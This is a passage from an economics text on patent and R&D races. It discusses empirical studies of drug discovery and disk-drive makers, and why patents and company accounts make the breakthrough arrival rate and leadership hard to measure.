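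The second prediction failed more clearly. The researchers measured productivity as the number of important patents per dollar, counting an invention only if the firm had sought patents on it in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan. A firm whose rivals were 10 percent more productive than average was itself about 2 percent more productive. OHE reports that this held after controls for the firm's size, its mix of programmes, its past success and new scientific opportunities.

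This result is relevant to the arrival assumption because patents per dollar roughly measure the arrival rate that a dollar buys. If firms' breakthroughs arrived independently, a rival's success would not affect that rate. Cockburn and Henderson conclude that firms learn from each other's results, but unmeasured scientific advances that helped every firm at once could produce the same pattern. The study doesn't test whether the rate stays constant while a firm waits for a breakthrough.

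Cockburn and Henderson do not reject strategic behaviour altogether, because so many patterns of spending can be an equilibrium of some model. But they think the most extreme predictions, in which racing wastes most of the prize's value, describe this industry poorly. Drug research usually offers several prizes, and a second or third drug of the same type may suit patients who can't take the first. The study covers only discovery, though, and firms may race harder in the clinical trials that follow.

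### Disk drives

Disk-drive makers seem to have raced more openly. Lerner (1997), in *An empirical exploration of a technology race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. He controlled for technological opportunity, access to finance and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and in periods with many entrants. He expected less strategic interaction in both cases, so this difference makes it more likely that the firms were responding to each other.

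The finding that trailing firms innovate more contradicts the ranking of leader and follower in the staged races, but it doesn't contradict a constant arrival rate. Lerner notes that his results agree with Reinganum's work. One mechanism she studied elsewhere is that a successful incumbent's new product replaces its own profitable one, so the incumbent has less to gain from innovating again.

Even the race for a single breakthrough shows this. Suppose one of the two firms in the running example also earns 0.1 a year from an existing product until either firm succeeds. Its position before the breakthrough is then worth more, so it gains less by winning. It works at 0.62 and its rival at 0.68, although both have the same costs and memoryless technology. Accumulated knowledge can also make a follower work harder than a leader, so we can't tell from Lerner's result which explanation is right.

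His evidence concerns innovations, and a firm that innovates more often is not necessarily working harder. For example, a trailing firm may find it easier to improve its product because others have already shown how.

Innovating more also doesn't guarantee that a follower will take the lead. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tests a racing model with successive product generations on disk-drive data from 1977 to 1997. In the model, leadership persists once a generation is mature. Small firms that pioneer a new generation or improve a young one sell their own products, while those that improve a mature one license their improvements to others. The data give the model some support. Like Lerner's study, it tests how a firm's position affects its strategy and doesn't isolate the arrival process.

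### What outsiders can't see

Industry studies rarely measure effort directly. Company accounts usually combine many projects, and a firm may raise its total research budget while slowing down in one race. Cockburn and Henderson needed internal records to separate the programmes, so they could study only ten firms. Patent counts avoid this problem but reflect luck as well as effort.

Patents also record winners, which can distort estimates of the arrival rate. When two equally fast firms race for a single breakthrough, the first success takes, on average, half as long as either firm would need alone. A researcher who saw only the winners' completion times and ignored the losers would estimate an arrival rate twice as high as either firm's.

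Testing whether the breakthrough rate is constant within a stage requires data on when each firm started that stage, how hard it worked, and when it succeeded or stopped. Lichtenberg's data on defence projects come closest, but his completion dates are for whole projects rather than individual stages.

Hidden breakthroughs also make it hard to know who is leading. The firm with the best product on the market may be behind in developing the next one. If a researcher mistakes the follower for the leader in a quarter of the races, the measured difference between leaders' and followers' average speeds will be half the true difference. In the two-stage example, the researcher would measure a difference of 0.11 instead of 0.22.

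The firms themselves may not know who is ahead. When progress is hidden, as in Kocourek's race, a firm can't respond to its rival's breakthrough when it happens. Rivals' spending might then be only weakly correlated, even though each firm worries constantly about the other. Testing such a model would require knowing what each firm believed about its rival at the time, which patents and accounts don't record.
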